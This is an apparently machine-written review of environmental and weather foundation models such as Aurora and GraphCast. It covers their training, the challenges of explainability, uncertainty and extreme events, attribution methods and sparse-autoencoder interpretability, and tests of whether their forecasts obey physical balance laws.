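# Foundation models for environmental science: black-box trust, uncertainty and extreme events

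## What are environmental foundation models, and where do they fall short?

An environmental foundation model is a large neural network that developers pre-train on broad data about the Earth, such as decades of weather records or satellite images. They then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models of this kind in any field, and the best-known examples work with language. Environmental foundation models forecast weather and air pollution, map land cover from space and estimate how much oxygen a lake holds.

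Physics-based models, which are much older than foundation models, compute the future by solving equations for physical processes, such as the motion of air or the flow of heat through water. Scientists can inspect how these models work, but nobody can write down every equation, and solving them all would take too much computation. Modellers therefore approximate the processes that are too small or too poorly understood (clouds are the standard example) and spend a long time tuning the approximations. Task-specific learned models instead fit patterns in data, with a separate model for each task. In *Foundation Models for Environmental Science*, a survey of the field, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that this separates related problems, such as predicting water temperature and predicting streamflow, even though common processes influence both. The hope is that a foundation model will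 learn these common processes once for all the tasks.

Yu and colleagues label physics-based models 1.0, data-driven models 2.0, hybrids of the two 3.0, and foundation models 4.0. The later approaches have not replaced the earlier ones, although the numbering suggests they have. Weather foundation models still get most of their training data from physics-based models.

Aurora, from Microsoft Research, is the clearest case of the two stages. It has 1.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) describe pre-training it on more than a million hours of forecasts, weather reconstructions and climate simulations, which took about two and a half weeks on 32 graphics processors. They then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves and weather on a finer grid. For air pollution,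 they also trained a version without pre-training, and the pre-trained version did better on every target, by 54% on average. Air pollution is a favourable test for pre-training, though, because the best training data ran only from October 2017 to May 2022, which left the other version little to learn from.

Adapting a pre-trained model can require little training. *FlowDA* (2026) adapted Aurora to estimate the current state of the atmosphere from observations, a task it was not built for, by training 37 million parameters, equivalent to less than 3% of the original network. *WIND* (2026) uses one pre-trained model of the atmosphere for new tasks without any fine-tuning. It is less clear whether broad pre-training helps in general. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis still being tested, and note that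 some poorly matched mixtures of data made some predictions worse in Aurora's experiments.

### One forecast, step by step

Every forecast starts from values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point of a global grid, at many heights. No network of instruments measures all of these, so the European weather centre ECMWF fills the gaps by data assimilation. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) explains that this method combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. Meteorologists call the result an analysis.

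An AI weather model, a neural network that learned from past data to forecast the atmosphere, takes over from there. Aurora reads the two most recent states, six hours apart. An encoder compresses them into an internal three-dimensional representation, a processor moves that representation forward in time, and a decoder turns it back into weather variables. Beucler and colleagues write the general step as

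$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \ldots)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current state, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $f_\theta$ is the trained network, which outputs the change to add. In a rollout, the model's output at each step becomes input for the next. After $n$ steps the forecast has a lead time of $n\Delta t$, which is the gap between the start of the forecast and the moment it describes. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 passes through the network, and from the third pass on, all of Aurora's input states are its own earlier predictions.

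A deterministic forecast gives one value for each place and time. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period, and the spread among them represents uncertainty. The usual benchmarks are HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system, and the IFS ensemble from the same system.

Training applies the same step to past weather. Developers most often use ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which is a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network receives ERA5 states from a moment in 1987, for example, and predicts the state six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the ERA5 state for that hour and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Aurora's pre-training repeated this kind of update 150,000 times on a mixture of datasets.

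The learned model depends on physics-based modelling for both its training data and its starting state. Beucler and colleagues note that physics-based forecasts also supply the benchmarks, and they warn that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, AI forecasting will too. Errors in the training data also carry over to the AI models. ERA5 misjudges the intensity of tropical cyclones, and the models trained on it have trouble predicting intensity too. In the forecasts of 2023's Typhoon Saola that Beucler and colleagues examined, two AI models placed the storm's track realistically for the first few days but had trouble with its strength.

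Developers have started to make their models less dependent on the analysis. *WeatherNext 3*, Google DeepMind's model of September 2026, takes in recent satellite data alongside the analysis and trains partly on weather-station readings. ECMWF is now running an experimental system in real time that forecasts from observations without an analysis. Beucler and colleagues point out that even these efforts use observational products that involve some physical modelling.

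### Five families and a loose label

WeatherNext 3 is a current example of a weather foundation model. It produces hourly output, with surface conditions on a 0.1-degree grid, or about 11 kilometres at the equator.

The second family is climate emulators, learned models that simulate years or decades to reproduce the statistics of climate rather than the weather on particular days. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, ACE2, as an emulator of the atmosphere that learned from ERA5 and a physics-based model. In *AI and climate modeling update*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) finds that such emulators do well in limited situations, but he does not yet regard any of them as a real climate model.

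Galaz and colleagues point to Prithvi-100M, a satellite observation model from IBM and NASA. Users adapt its pre-trained network to tasks like classifying land cover or monitoring disasters. Google's AlphaEarth combines satellite images with climate records, geophysical measurements and text.

Foundation models are less developed in hydrology and ecology. Yu and colleagues cite their own hydrological model of lakes, which predicts water temperature together with an ecological variable, dissolved oxygen. Warm water holds less oxygen, so a temperature reading on one day can improve the oxygen estimate for another. Most other working systems in ecology are narrower. The FathomNet platform, for example, applies deep learning to millions of underwater images to identify marine species.

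Under a strict definition, developers pre-train a foundation model broadly and then adapt it. Aurora and Prithvi-100M clearly qualify, and the lake model does too if its fairly narrow subject is broad enough. WeatherNext 3 is better described as a forecaster and ACE2 as an emulator, since each was built for a specific task.

The literature uses the term "foundation model" more loosely. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Weather and Climate Data Understanding*, separated foundation models from task-specific ones, yet discussed Pangu-Weather, a dedicated forecaster from Huawei, among the steps towards a universal model. Yu and colleagues include NeuralGCM, which has a physics-based core. *Earth Science Foundation Models* (2026) covers FuXi, another forecaster, alongside Aurora. Beucler and colleagues make a more useful distinction, placing Pangu-Weather, Google's GraphCast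 and ECMWF's AIFS under forecasting and reserving "foundation model" for Aurora, Prithvi WxC (an atmospheric relative of Prithvi-100M) and the earlier ClimaX. By that definition there are few foundation models for weather, which is also what *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025) found.

Whether a model is called a foundation model matters when applying evidence from one model to another. A failure in GraphCast suggests that Aurora may have the same problem, because both models forecast in successive steps of several hours and both learned from reanalysis. Aurora would still need its own test, because its wider pre-training might help.

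### Six challenges that an average score does not settle

Yu and colleagues end their survey with six challenges: explainability, hallucination, uncertainty, extreme events, errors that accumulate over long predictions, and the computation needed for inference (running a trained model). A shorter version, *A Survey of Foundation Models for Environmental Science* (2025), emphasizes scientists' distrust of "black-box" models. Both papers review other people's work and identify these problems without measuring them, and parts of the list have become outdated since the spring of 2025.

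The case for these models usually rests on an average score, most commonly root mean square error (RMSE). RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the verification reference across all places and times. The verification reference is the dataset that the scorer has agreed to treat as correct.

An overall score can hide the cases where a model is less accurate. Bodnar and colleagues compared Aurora's pollution forecasts with those of CAMS, Europe's physics-based system for atmospheric composition, measuring RMSE against CAMS's own analysis. Aurora matched or beat CAMS on 74% of targets, each a combination such as one gas at one height and lead time. But CAMS was better at twelve-hour forecasts of every gas in the lower atmosphere, where people breathe.

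A model's test scores can also become outdated as the climate changes. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, ran Aurora through the years 1969 to 2022 with its parameters fixed and scored it against ERA5. Its errors in near-surface temperature were larger when the distribution of temperatures had moved further from the historical reference. This association doesn't prove cause, but it suggests that a good result from one test period may overstate the model's accuracy in a warmer one.

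An average score doesn't measure explainability, because it compares outputs and ignores how the model reached them. Yu and colleagues stress that environmental scientists want to understand a process as well as predict it. Explainability also matters in practice, because two networks could have the same RMSE even if one captured a physical relationship and the other exploited a correlation that happens to hold throughout the archive. The difference would show only when the correlation stopped holding.

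Yu and colleagues use "hallucination", a term borrowed from language models, for output that looks plausible but is wrong. They worry most about conditions absent from pre-training. The risk is clearest when a model fills in missing data, for instance in a region with no sensors. There are no observations there to check the output against, so users can judge the model only by its good scores in well-observed regions.

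RMSE gives the typical size of a model's past errors, but an emergency planner needs to know how uncertain today's forecast is, which varies with conditions. Yu and colleagues warn that a flood warning with no statement of its uncertainty can set off a costly overreaction or leave people underprepared. They blame patchy data, the computing power needed to run many forecasts and the difficulty of explaining probabilities to non-specialists. Their criticism that the methods are underdeveloped is now out of date, at least for weather, because Beucler and colleagues report well-calibrated AI ensembles, whose stated probabilities match how often events occur. Aurora itself remains deterministic, although *Xaurora* (2026) converts it into a model that can generate many forecasts from the same starting conditions.

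An overall error score can hide large errors on extreme events. Suppose a model makes 10,000 temperature forecasts and is off by 1°C every time. Its RMSE is 1.00. If it instead misses the ten hottest readings by 8°C and the other errors stay the same, it would be useless in a heatwave, but its RMSE would rise only to 1.03. Galaz and colleagues warn of a similar problem in training, where a model can learn to predict averages well and extremes poorly because nothing explicitly penalises it for missing outliers. The usual remedies are to give rare events more weight or to add artificial examples, but Yu and colleagues doubt that these are enough when there are so few real examples. They also describe specialised scores for extremes as largely undeveloped.

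Errors accumulate over a rollout because each step inherits the mistakes of the one before. Yu and colleagues add that a single missed extreme can throw off every later step. A score applies only to the lead time at which it was measured, so skill at three days does not imply skill at three weeks. Beucler and colleagues cite the ChaosBench benchmark, in which models built for ordinary weather forecasting often did worse after about ten days than a forecast of the long-term average for the season. They also caution that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a more realistic climate when the same model runs for decades.

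Yu and colleagues are concerned about the computation inference needs for demanding tasks, such as fine-grained simulation of large regions over long periods, or answers in the middle of a disaster. Engineers can shrink a network to speed it up, but this often reduces accuracy or explainability. Some forecasts already run quickly. Bodnar and colleagues report that Aurora needs about 1.1 seconds on one graphics processor for each hour of a pollution forecast, so a five-day forecast takes a little over two minutes. They estimate that this is roughly 50,000 times faster than CAMS.

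## Can anyone see how a model reaches its forecast?

People call AI weather models black boxes because nobody can read the reasons for a forecast from their parameters, even though the parameters are often public. Google DeepMind, for example, has published GraphCast's code and all 36.7 million of its trained parameters. In a physics-based model, a programmer can point to the code that approximates how clouds form. GraphCast has no such code, because training adjusted all the parameters together to reduce one overall error, and none of them had to represent anything a meteorologist would recognise.

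Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that large physics-based models are also hard to trace, because so many processes interact in them. But the opacity of learned models causes practical problems, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*. Meteorologists hesitate to act on a forecast they can't explain, and developers can't easily find the source of an error.

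A forecaster who asks for an explanation may want to know why the model strengthened one particular storm, while a developer may want to know how it forecasts storms in general. The forecaster usually looks for the inputs that influenced that forecast, but the developer also has to examine the computation between input and output.

### Tracing one forecast back to its inputs

Attribution methods give each input a score for its influence on a prediction. The simplest uses gradients. Suppose a model predicts strong winds over the Bay of Biscay. The analyst first chooses a single number to explain, such as the average wind speed there, and calls it $f(x)$, where $x$ stands for all the input values. A program runs the forecast, then works backwards through the network and calculates

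$$A_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

for every input $i$. This is the change in wind speed per unit of change in that input, for very small changes. Training relies on the same backward calculation to adjust the parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed. Plotted on a map, large values mark the places where a small change in today's weather would most alter the forecast.

Weather centres have done something similar for decades. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains that the calculation is equivalent to running an adjoint model, a companion program that works backwards through a physics-based forecast to calculate how sensitive the result is to earlier conditions. This lets researchers compare the two kinds of model. Higgs and colleagues describe a test on the storm Xynthia in which an AI model's gradients and a physics-based adjoint identified the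 same narrow band of moisture as the main driver of the storm's strengthening.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. SHAP, a method based on game theory, divides the prediction itself among the inputs. It starts from a baseline, such as average conditions, and switches inputs from their baseline values to their real ones in every possible combination. The score of input $i$ is its average effect when it joins the others:

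$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values. For example, a model might predict rainfall from humidity at points A and B. It predicts 2 mm with both inputs at the baseline, 6 mm with only A real, 5 mm with only B real and 8 mm with both real. A adds 4 mm if it comes first and 3 mm if it comes second, so its score is the average, 3.5 mm. B's score is 2.5 mm, and the two scores add up to the 6 mm difference between the forecast and the baseline.

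Testing every combination of included and omitted inputs takes four model runs for two inputs and more than a billion for thirty. A quarter-degree global grid has more than a million points, so analysts use approximations or group the inputs.

The choice of baseline also changes which question the scores answer. Higgs and colleagues recount an example from *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), in which a network estimates the average global temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. Two baselines produce different maps of scores, both of them correct. With a baseline of zero, the scores explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they highlight the tropics and subtropics. With the average for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than that period, and they highlight land and the mid-latitude oceans.

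### Why neighbouring inputs spoil the map

Humidity at one grid point is usually close to humidity at the next. If two neighbouring readings, $h_1$ and $h_2$, were equal throughout the training data, a network that computes $3h_1 + 3h_2$ would make the same forecasts on that data as one that computes $6h_1$ or $10h_1 - 4h_2$. But the first network's gradient map would show equal weight on both points, the second's would show no weight on the second point, and the third's would suggest that humidity at the second point reduces rainfall. Each map would describe its own network accurately, but a meteorologist who read any of them as a map of what causes rain could be badly misled.

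SHAP has a further problem with correlated inputs. To score one point, it may combine a humid reading there with a dry baseline value at a neighbouring point, a state the atmosphere rarely produces. The network never trained on such states, so its responses to them may mean little. Higgs and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much this distorts explanations of realistic Earth system models. However, they take early synthetic experiments by Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, as a sign that the effect is significant.

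The usual remedy is to score whole groups of neighbouring points, but someone has to choose the groups. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* tried several groupings on FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog, and found that the explanations depended heavily on the choice of grouping. It recommends comparing several groupings, because seeing where the explanations agree and disagree gives some idea of the scale of the patterns the network learned.

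Errors in attribution maps are hard to detect. According to *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), researchers had mostly judged these methods on problems where they thought they knew what the map should look like. A method can do well on such a test by producing maps that merely look plausible. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) compared maps with known correct attributions and found that the maps from two methods had correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with them, because those methods showed every feature as a positive contribution.

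A map that faithfully shows how an accurate model responds to its inputs can still show incorrect physics. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on simulations of a fluid heated from below. All four forecast well, with relative errors below about 0.12 after 100 steps. They then compared each network's gradients with those of an adjoint built for the same simulation, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The most accurate network scored about 0.8, but the second most accurate scored about 0.3, no better than the least accurate.

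Higgs and colleagues found a reason for this in a much smaller system, the three equations that Edward Lorenz used in 1963 to study chaos. Their network forecast the system almost perfectly, explaining 99.99% of the variance. Yet its gradients matched those of the true equations worst in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Errors barely grow in these regions, so a network can learn the wrong sensitivities and lose almost no accuracy. The Lorenz system is far simpler than the weather, but GraphCast has shown a related fault. Higgs and colleagues cite a comparison with a physics-based model in which GraphCast's gradients overstated the influence of moisture about tenfold.

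### Sparse autoencoders and the search for features

Researchers who want to understand the model rather than one forecast look at its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its output. GraphCast represents the weather on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 activations at each point, and updates them through 16 layers. A single activation can respond to several unrelated weather patterns, so examining activations one at a time often explains little.

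MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, borrowed a tool from research on language models, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They took the 512 activations at a mesh point after layer 8 and called them $v$. The autoencoder's first half turns $v$ into 4,096 scores, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Its second half rebuilds the original activations from the scores that remain:

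$$\hat{v} = W\alpha + b$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of scores, $b$ is a constant offset and each column of $W$ is a feature. A feature is a fixed pattern across the 512 activations, and its score measures how strongly that pattern appears at one mesh point. Plotting a feature's score at every mesh point gives a world map that researchers can compare with the weather. The autoencoder does not label the features, so people have to work out what each one corresponds to.

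In its common form, the autoencoder's training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy the activations by using thousands of features a little, which would be no easier to read than the original. MacMillan and Ouellette tried this penalty but had trouble with features that never switched on. They replaced it with the limit of 32 and added a small term to the loss to activate unused features. They trained the autoencoder on 2.39 billion sets of activations, collected by running GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5.

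Some of the features looked like weather patterns or geography. Two rose and fell with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast never receives as an input. This is only a correlation, and many things at the poles follow the seasons. Other features followed the geometry of GraphCast's mesh and often had nothing to do with the weather. As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and yearly rhythms, because the weather data do. The trained model's features looked more like weather systems, but the researchers judged this by eye.

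For a firmer test, MacMillan and Ouellette compared each feature with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2021. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cyclones found and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, while the best single activation scored 0.01. The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, because a single activation reached 0.30. No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled pressure system obstructs the usual airflow.

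### Turning a hurricane up and down

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone feature, number 3243, while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida. The forecast started from 28 August 2021, as the storm was beginning to intensify rapidly, and ran for 40 steps, or ten days. At every step they paused the model at layer 8, multiplied the feature's score by $1+\gamma$, rebuilt the activations and let the forecast continue. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors wouldn't affect the result. The values of $\gamma$ ranged from −0.5, which halves the feature, to +0.5.

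The forecast hurricane became steadily stronger as $\gamma$ rose and weaker as it fell, in both wind speed and central pressure. It kept roughly the same track and still died out over land. For moderate changes, the winds around the eye also stayed in balance with the pressure, as they do in a real storm. But at $\gamma = +0.5$, the hurricane grew to a physically unrealistic strength. The other cyclones the researchers tried responded similarly.

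### Whether the features come back

An autoencoder starts from random values, so a second training run may divide the same activations differently. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained five autoencoders from different random seeds at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, 80 in all. They compared the features with 205 observed cyclones from 2018 and 2019, at 2,115 moments six hours apart. The cyclones' positions came from an international archive of storm tracks, and the air pressure from ERA5.

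In the main layer-8 autoencoder, the feature that best located cyclones had a median F1 of 0.512, close to the earlier result. The match varied over a storm's life. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the feature was weak while the storm formed, reached an F1 of 0.846 on 1 September and faded before the storm ended. The same feature also followed the shape of the low-pressure area, with a median correlation of 0.644. Information about intensity was spread over the equivalent of about 700 features, compared with about 18 for position.

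With every seed, several features shared the information about a cyclone, and some of them followed both its position and its pressure pattern. The individual features were less stable. At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five seeds, and the main autoencoder happened to give the most favourable result. Feature numbers are also arbitrary, so feature 1710 follows Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder but is the second-best cyclone locator in Liu and colleagues' main one. No single feature can therefore be called GraphCast's cyclone feature.

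Liu and colleagues also found a sign of the forecast forming inside GraphCast. In the earlier layers, the feature that best located the cyclone matched its current position more closely than its position six hours later, the time GraphCast predicts. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position more closely.

Most of this evidence comes from GraphCast, but *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) also reported physically meaningful features in a weather model built on a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The paper used a nonlinear variant of the sparse autoencoder.

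### Looking at the activations directly

Researchers can also explore a model without training an autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents an open-source program that lets a user draw a circle on a weather map and see which of GraphCast's activations are strongest inside it. The program then finds the combination of activations that varies most within the circle and plots it over the whole globe. Researchers need some way to sort the activations because even the small version of GraphCast used in the paper produces almost 84 million of them in one six-hour step.

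In one of the researchers' two case studies, circling a trough of low pressure over North America produced a pattern of paired positive and negative areas that matched other troughs across the Northern Hemisphere. In the other, circling an area over the Sahel produced a pattern that closely resembled that of humidity, especially at low latitudes. Two activations contributed strongly to both patterns, and one was also strong over most of Africa, which the researchers couldn't explain. They present the tool as a source of hypotheses, and in the case studies they compared maps from a few dates by eye.

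*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, is more systematic and also covers Aurora. It converts the activations after each layer of GraphCast, Aurora and the coarser-grid ArchesWeather into ordinary weather maps, which show roughly what each model would forecast if it stopped there. In all three, the early layers made broad corrections and the later ones added finer detail, and the error against ERA5 fell at almost every layer. Much of the forecast was in place before the first of these layers. At that point, the mean squared error for most variables was already down to 30–70% of that of a no-change forecast in GraphCast, and 50–85% in Aurora.

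The early maps may owe a little of their forecasting skill to the method used to read them, a simple conversion that Beylich and colleagues trained to turn each layer's activations into the final layer's. But the similarity between three quite different designs is the best evidence so far that a finding about how GraphCast works can carry over to a foundation model like Aurora.

### From a readable feature to a trustworthy forecast

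The Ida experiment shows that changing GraphCast's hurricane feature changes the strength of the forecast storm, which is more than a correlation could show. It doesn't show that GraphCast understands hurricanes, will forecast them reliably, or even normally depends on the feature, because the largest reduction only halved it. A better test would be to remove the feature completely and measure how much worse the forecast becomes. MacMillan and Ouellette also raise the possibility that the later layers repair a disturbed forecast, in which case the realistic balance of wind and pressure would be weak evidence about the feature itself. The experiment also provides no evidence about storms that the feature misses, because their score is zero and multiplying it leaves it at zero. Liu and colleagues claim only that features correspond to cyclones, and say their results leave open whether GraphCast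 uses them.

A large part of the model also remains unexplained, although nobody has reliably measured how much. MacMillan and Ouellette plot the reconstruction error for autoencoders of different sizes, but they don't convert it into a share of GraphCast's forecasting skill. They discuss only about a dozen of the 4,096 features individually, all from one layer. They also leave out the activations on the 327,660 connections between mesh points. These activations carry information from layer to layer, and there are eight times as many of them as there are at the points themselves.

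The most useful explanation would let people predict when a model will fail. The work on fog in *Aggregating XAI methods for insights into geoscience models* comes closest. Krell, Kamangir and Collins found that FogNet relied on patterns typical of the most common kind of fog in its data to predict every kind. This gives forecasters a specific reason to distrust it on the rarer kinds, and its developers something to fix. But they identified a weakness without predicting that a particular forecast would fail. For extreme events, Higgs and colleagues suggest that unrealistic gradients could be a warning that a model has failed to learn the underlying physics, but they list this as future work.

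Gradients have been more successful at tracing errors after the event. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) used them to adjust GraphCast's starting state until its forecast best matched weather that had already been observed. Higgs and colleagues report that this approach cut ten-day errors by 86%. Because it requires observations of the weather being forecast, it can't provide warnings in real time.

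Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience* that showing how models reach their decisions would encourage people to trust and adopt them. They may well be right, but a persuasive explanation could raise confidence in a bad model just as easily as in a good one. Forecasters can also reasonably rely on a model that nobody understands if it has a long record of success in similar conditions, and researchers can check, without looking inside the model, whether its output obeys physical laws. Explanations would add most where the record is short, as it is for extreme events.

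The cyclone features might warn forecasters that a forecast is likely to be poor. Feature scores are available as soon as the model runs, before anyone knows how the storm will develop. The features would be useful to a forecaster if storms with weak or scattered scores had worse forecasts, and if the scores gave more warning than the spread of an ordinary ensemble. Liu and colleagues compared their features with the position and pressure of real storms, but not with GraphCast's forecast errors.

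## Do the forecasts obey physics?

Researchers can test whether a forecast obeys physics without examining the model's inner workings. The forecast includes wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, and physical laws connect these variables. For example, researchers can calculate the wind implied by the predicted pressure pattern and compare it with the wind the model predicted.

RMSE can't reveal this kind of mismatch because it is calculated separately for each variable. Suppose one model forecasts a storm with the right shape and matching winds but places it 200 km too far east. The forecast is physically sound, but it has large errors where the storm should be and where the model puts it. Another model forecasts a faint, blurred area of low pressure with winds that don't fit it. The second forecast may well have the lower RMSE, and training on squared error encourages such blurring.

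### Four tests

Away from the equator and well above the ground, two forces on the air almost cancel. One pushes air from high pressure towards low, and the other is the Coriolis force, a sideways push that comes from the Earth's rotation. The wind therefore blows roughly along lines of equal pressure instead of across them, a state called geostrophic balance. Meteorologists usually express the pressure pattern as geopotential, $\Phi$, which is roughly the height of a given pressure level multiplied by gravity. The balanced wind is

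$$u_g = -\frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y}, \qquad v_g = \frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

where $u_g$ is the eastward wind, $v_g$ is the northward wind, $x$ and $y$ are distances east and north, and $f$ measures the strength of the Coriolis effect at that latitude. At 45°N, if a pressure level drops by 60 metres over 500 km towards the pole, the balanced wind is a westerly of about 11 metres per second. Real winds depart slightly from this balance. The departures matter because they make air converge and rise, which produces rain, so a good model should reproduce them rather than remove them.

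Hydrostatic balance applies in the vertical, where the pressure difference across a layer of air supports the layer's weight. Warm air takes up more room, so the thickness of a layer between two pressure levels depends on its temperature:

$$\Phi_{500} - \Phi_{850} = R_d\,\bar{T}_v \ln\!\left(\frac{850}{500}\right)$$

The subscripts are pressures in hectopascals (hPa), $R_d$ is the gas constant for dry air and $\bar{T}_v$ is the layer's average temperature, adjusted for moisture. Warming this layer by 1°C should thicken it by about 15 metres. If a model predicts the warming without the thickening, its temperature and pressure fields are inconsistent.

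An energy spectrum shows how much of the wind's kinetic energy belongs to weather patterns of each size. Researchers split the wind field into waves, as one can split a sound into frequencies, and label each wave by its wavenumber, roughly the number of wavelengths that fit around the globe. Wavenumber 100 corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 km. Too little energy at short wavelengths means the forecast is blurred, and too much suggests noise.

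The last test measures the growth of tiny errors. Researchers run a model several times from almost identical starting states and track how fast the forecasts separate, usually by the difference kinetic energy:

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

The variance of the eastward and northward winds across the runs measures how much the runs differ. In detailed physics-based simulations, tiny differences grow fastest in storm clouds and scramble the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread to larger scales, reaching even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Smaller initial differences grow faster, so each further improvement in measurement precision would extend the forecast by less. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. It differs from ordinary chaos, in which errors grow at the same rate whatever their size and better measurements keep extending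 the forecast.

### First findings from Pangu-Weather

Early warnings came from evaluating Pangu-Weather. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023 preprint, published 2024) found that the model's forecasts lost energy at wavelengths below about 500–700 km, although its grid points are only about 28 km apart. The forecast winds departed too little from geostrophic balance, and the departures shrank further with lead time. Over a few days in September 2023, vertical motion over the oceans was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at the same nominal resolution. A forecaster who used such a model to find areas of rising air and rain could be misled even when the pressure map looked plausible.

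The evidence on whether AI models keep winds in balance with the height field was mixed. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. The height fields from several AI models were so noisy that the balanced winds calculated from them looked unphysical. But after smoothing the fields, the team could not conclude that the balance differed from that in physics-based models.

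In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather completely failed to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. Taken at face value, its forecasts would mean that there is no fundamental limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) repeated the test on six AI models. Each model ran five forecasts from 26 June 2021, a date with strong storms over North America, with the uncertainty in the starting state reduced to a thousandth of its usual size. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, difference kinetic energy (DKE) grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such acceleration, so Aurora's much larger network and broad pre-training had not solved the problem.

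GraphCast, GenCast (a Google DeepMind model that generates ensembles), FourCastNet (from Nvidia) and NeuralGCM did show some rapid early error growth. But the errors were spread evenly over the map instead of concentrated in areas of rain, and at small scales they levelled off far too early. Selz and Craig attribute this early growth to numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when the same model was run on a conventional processor instead of a graphics processor. After about two days, though, errors in all the AI models grew at roughly the same rate as in the physics-based simulations, because the AI models had learned the slower error growth that dominates today's forecasts.

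### Balance over ten days

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same measures, comparing their ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020 with ERA5. Because perfect balance wasn't expected, each balance test took the forecast's typical departure from the formula and subtracted ERA5's, so zero is the best result. The paper also reported the wavelength at which a forecast's energy first drops below half of ERA5's, and whether the forecast atmosphere gained or lost water relative to ERA5.

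| Model | Wavelength where energy falls below half, 12 hours | Same, 10 days | Excess geostrophic imbalance, 10 days (m/s) | Excess hydrostatic imbalance, 10 days (m²/s²) | Water drift over 10 days (% per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 km | 112 km | +0.17 | −1.7 | −0.10 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 505 km | +1.76 | −12.3 | −0.27 |
| GraphCast | 320 km | 1,127 km | +2.08 | −19.5 | +0.18 |
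| NeuralGCM | 315 km | 315 km | −0.50 | −11.9 | +0.02 |
| FuXi | 334 km | 3,128 km | +28.79 | −33.6 | not tested |

FuXi clearly failed. By day ten, its winds largely no longer matched its pressure patterns, and it had too much energy at the finest scales, possibly from noise. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather stayed much closer to geostrophic balance, but their forecasts grew steadily blurrier. NeuralGCM, a hybrid with a physics-based core, kept a stable energy spectrum, although its coarser grid limits it to wavelengths above 315 km.

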